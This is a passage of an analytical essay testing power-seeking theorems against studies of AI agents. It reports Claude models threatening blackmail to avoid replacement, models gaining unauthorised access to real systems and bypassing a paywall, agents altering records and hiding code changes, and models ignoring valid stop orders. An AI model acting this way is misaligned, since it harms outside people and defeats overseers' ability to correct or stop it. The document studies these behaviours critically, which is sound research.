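The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment". A model working for a fictional company read internal emails suggesting that it would soon be replaced and revealing an executive's affair. Bölling reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96 per cent of tests. According to The Jerusalem Post, such behaviour was most likely when the model faced replacement or a direct conflict between the goals it had been given, and models from other developers behaved similarly.

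If the threat of replacement makes the model tend towards blackmail whatever its job is, then most goals would lead to blackmail. That would match the theorem's conclusion, but the goals would not be the reason. The model would resemble the agent that always took the cherry, which counts as retargetable only because no parameter favours death. To find out whether the assigned goal matters, researchers need to give the model the same emails with many different jobs, including some that its replacement would do equally well.

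Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This explanation doesn't involve usefulness either. The company says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models.

It may not have removed every behaviour of the same kind. In a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. They found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. The researchers chose these cases as starting points for better tests, so the cases don't show how often agents behave this way.

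### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares work of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those attempts produced striking anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that the trainers had been prompting it without realising.

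They think that research on AI scheming depends too much on anecdotes as well. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to them about being blind. A researcher had in fact suggested the website and done the browsing for the model. They also object to the way some studies count. The chess researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of hacking, on the grounds that such a move might be meant to confuse the opponent, but it might simply be a bad move. (The 74 per cent for o3 covers only attempts to rewrite the board, and the critics accept it.)

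Their objection to the shutdown tests matters more for prompted goals. A model told to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down has conflicting instructions. The critics compare it to a model that has to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. If that model's recommendation varied, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. As a control, researchers could give models equally contradictory instructions about something harmless. If models disobeyed these as often as the shutdown instructions, the tests would be evidence of how models handle confusing prompts, with very little bearing on shutdown.

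They also argue that an elaborate fictional story can lead a model to the answer. The researchers who ran the blackmail test acknowledged in their supplementary material that its story put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

The critique doesn't seem to have drawn a detailed published reply, but people who run such tests can defend them as showing only that a behaviour is possible. One group, whose model hid insider trading from its manager, called its result an "existence proof" and said that it drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was. Such a proof has some use here, because if even one prompt favours B, the model is not like the agent that always chooses death, to which the theorem doesn't apply. But one prompt doesn't show how many others favour B, which we would need to know to say that most do.

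Researchers have also since run better-controlled studies, and models have misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. About a year after the critique appeared, its authors' own institute recorded some of the clearest examples.

### When tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Every run had the same kind of goal, so this 21 per cent rate doesn't describe the model's behaviour across a range of tasks.

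In September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during similar exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

In the worst of the four cases, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed for its task, and later got into a real company's database. Seeking money to complete a task that isn't about money is almost a textbook example of instrumental convergence. Yet Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. It attributes their behavior to recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

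The investigators also changed details of the situation and reran the models from the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. These comparisons are controlled in the way the critics wanted, but the investigators varied the evidence and kept the goal the same.

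Another experiment comes close to meeting the theorem's condition. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, so the model had to either give up or break the rules. This is a more dangerous version of the office agent's problem with the south report. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

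By the theorem's definition, this prompt favours B for Mythos 5 and A for the newer models. If every other prompt in its orbit gave the same results, nobody could retarget the newer models from A to B, and the theorem would imply nothing about them. They would still take a harmful action almost one time in three, so a model that fails the theorem's condition is not necessarily safe.

These rates may not apply to everyday work, because the models had been told to attack something and the newer ones took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

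### Ordinary administrative work

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested duller tasks in *SysAdmin*. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a closed test environment and gave them routine jobs, such as creating a user account or finding the process using the most computing power. Each run had ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Every model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

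In two conditions, the agent was warned that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the automatic checks. In two, it was told that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A language model then judged whether the agent had done more than the task required in a way that suggested power-seeking.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 per cent, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. After correcting for the judge's errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated the rate at 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.2, 1.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1 per cent for the other four models. They think some of Gemini's cases came from confusion, because it tended to start on later tasks after seeing their names in the queue. The threat of termination made no clear difference. The judge flagged 2 per cent of tasks with neither notice, 1 per cent with the threat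 alone and 2.1 per cent with both.

Every model attempted each of the same ten tasks 40 times. Except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, no model had more than eight flagged attempts in total, so none could have sought power in more than a fifth of its attempts at any one task. The other six models therefore nearly always stayed in A on these tasks.

The low rates are only weak evidence against the theorem, because Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could complete without extra power, and treated any access a task did require as legitimate. These tasks are like the office example with all four reports arriving before six o'clock, a case in which the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to postpone its shutdown. The low rates are stronger evidence against the idea that training has given these models a general habit of gathering power, since such a habit should appear even in tasks that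 don't require extra power.

Two results suggest that longer or harder work could be different. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns were flagged 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for those that took five or fewer, though the pattern was clear in only some of the models. Grok 4 Fast, the only model with no confirmed power-seeking, also had the lowest completion rate and tended to give up after a few turns. Like DQN in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it may have avoided power-seeking partly because it did not persist.

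In some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent. Both treated the alerts as possibly fake. The alerts were real and the models kept working, though caution about suspicious messages is a good quality in an administrator. The researchers did not count these rejections in the power-seeking score, which depends heavily on which outcomes they put in B. If B includes every outcome in which the agent carries on after a valid order to stop, Claude Opus 4.6's rate rises from about 1 per cent to well over half in the situations where an alert arrived.

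The study has other limits. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared and assumed the rest were fine. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models under test.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The main evidence on everyday tasks outside a test environment is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). It describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a restriction, and getting around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the cyber incidents.

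A case from Georgia became public later that month. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using Claude for an internal statistics project that needed public data. The state charges a fee for its totals of votes cast, and Claude obtained them without paying and without anyone asking it to. Anthropic says Claude did not access any individual voter's records or change anything.

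People really do set goals like this, and nobody designed the situation to tempt the model. But we can't tell from a collection of incidents how often they happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. The review began with cybersecurity tests, then widened, and was still under way when Anthropic published.

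*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates for that earlier model. Automatic monitors found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds during a long job. If exactly 0.01 per cent of completions circumvented a restriction, independently of one another, about 5 per cent of jobs with 500 completions would include at least one. In practice, such actions probably cluster in the few jobs where a restriction is in the way, which would lower that share. The reported rates also exclude any cases the monitors missed.

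### Does a workaround count as power-seeking?

Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. By this definition, Claude wasn't seeking power when it took the vote counts, because the statistics project needed them. But they also list gaining privileges without authorisation as a common sign of power-seeking, which suggests that it was. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language model agents, uses a narrower definition that covers only actions aimed mainly at control, influence or surplus resources. Under that definition, an agent that takes one set of figures and uses it has not acquired surplus resources.

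The theorem doesn't need the label. We can let B contain every outcome in which the agent ends up with restricted data that nobody allowed it to have. The statistics project then led to B, and a project that used free data would presumably have stayed in A. The south report and the north one differ in the same way, except that in the statistics project Claude could also have finished by asking someone to pay the fee.

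It seems best to call the workaround a power-gaining step, since the agent got access that no one had given it, but not to treat it as evidence that the agent collects more power than its tasks need. An agent that takes only what each task needs will cause more trouble on demanding tasks than on easy ones, while an agent that collects surplus power will do so whatever the task. The theorem, when applied to prompts, predicts the first kind of behaviour, and nearly all the incidents Anthropic has described are of that kind.

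This also explains how the low rates in *SysAdmin* can be compatible with the 80 per cent in Anthropic's simulated exercise. Azarm and colleagues measured what models take when they don't need it, and Anthropic measured what they take when nothing else will work. (The models and the stakes differed too, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

### Turner's ways out

Turner suggested several ways an AI system might fall outside the theorems. One depends on knowing a lot about the goals people will give it. He imagined an agent that sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and a goal that gives no value to any course of events containing that pixel. Knowing this about the goal would let someone rule out most of the variants that favour power. Turner thought this approach risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment is not knowing what a goal will lead to.

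The Georgia case supports his worry. A company can learn from its request logs which tasks people set, but "compile these statistics" doesn't look like a request that leads to unauthorised access. To predict that, the company would also need to know which data sit behind a fee and what the model does when it encounters one.

Another way out is a decision rule with a built-in bias towards A, such as imitation learning, but imitation is safe only if the examples are safe. If Anthropic is right about the origin of the blackmail, imitation can also create a bias towards B. People have written many stories in which an AI resists being shut down, and a model that has learned from them may continue in the same way when its prompt describes a similar situation. In the OLMo-3 study, the copy that had learned only from example answers also gave more instrumental answers than the final model.

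Turner also mentioned that the symmetries behind the theorems might not hold. He didn't expect this to help much, because small irregularities in the world presumably don't stop agents from tending to stay alive. His most cautious suggestion, which companies that sell agents have not followed, was to avoid AI systems that act at all and only study what a trained model has learned.

He also saw a drawback to any complete escape. People want capable agents partly because they can gain access and resources for their users. An agent that could never enter B could not do jobs that require it, even when the user's request was legitimate.

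### Refusing some goals and following others

Developers have mostly tried something in between, letting people set almost any task but training the model to refuse certain outcomes or certain ways of reaching them. If this works, prompts can still redirect the model in other ways, but none can move it into B without permission, so the theorem doesn't apply to that choice of A and B.

Some results fit this description. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 75 to 81 per cent of its *SysAdmin* tasks, more than any other model, and never increased its own privileges or concealed what it was doing. Opus 4.7 became less willing to attack when it had reason to think the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning behind its incidents, which may partly explain why the newer models did better.

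However, training doesn't always stop a prompt from moving a model into B. To check that their judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire additional privileges, go beyond its tasks and persist despite signals to stop. The judge flagged power-seeking in all 40 runs, though this was only one model and it was following instructions. Anthropic's follow-up also suggests that training can remove one outcome, such as blackmail, and leave others, such as altering records. In that case B shrinks, but prompts can still reach it.

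None of these studies measures selective refusal directly. Doing so requires pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent has to gain power to finish. Low rates of power-seeking aren't enough, as three imaginary versions of the office agent show (the figures are invented):

| Agent | Delivers the north report | Postpones its shutdown for the south report |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, with no restraint | 95% | 80% |
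| Flexible, but refuses to postpone | 95% | 2% |
| Not very capable | 20% | 2% |

The second and third agents have the same result in the last column, but that doesn't mean they were equally well trained. The second can already postpone its shutdown and doesn't, while the third might start to as it becomes more capable. The researcher should also include a version in which the manager gives permission to postpone. An agent that still refused to postpone would be safe in this respect but would have lost some of its usefulness, which is the loss that concerned Turner.

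The tasks for such a test could come from real usage. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot project that let outside researchers use data on how people use Claude to study their own questions. Before using that data, the researchers tested their methods on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI systems. Someone studying retargetability could take requests from a collection like this, place each in an environment where the agent can act, and write the swapped version by hand. Chatbot conversations would still be a poor substitute for the jobs people give to agents, but records of those jobs are harder for outsiders to obtain.
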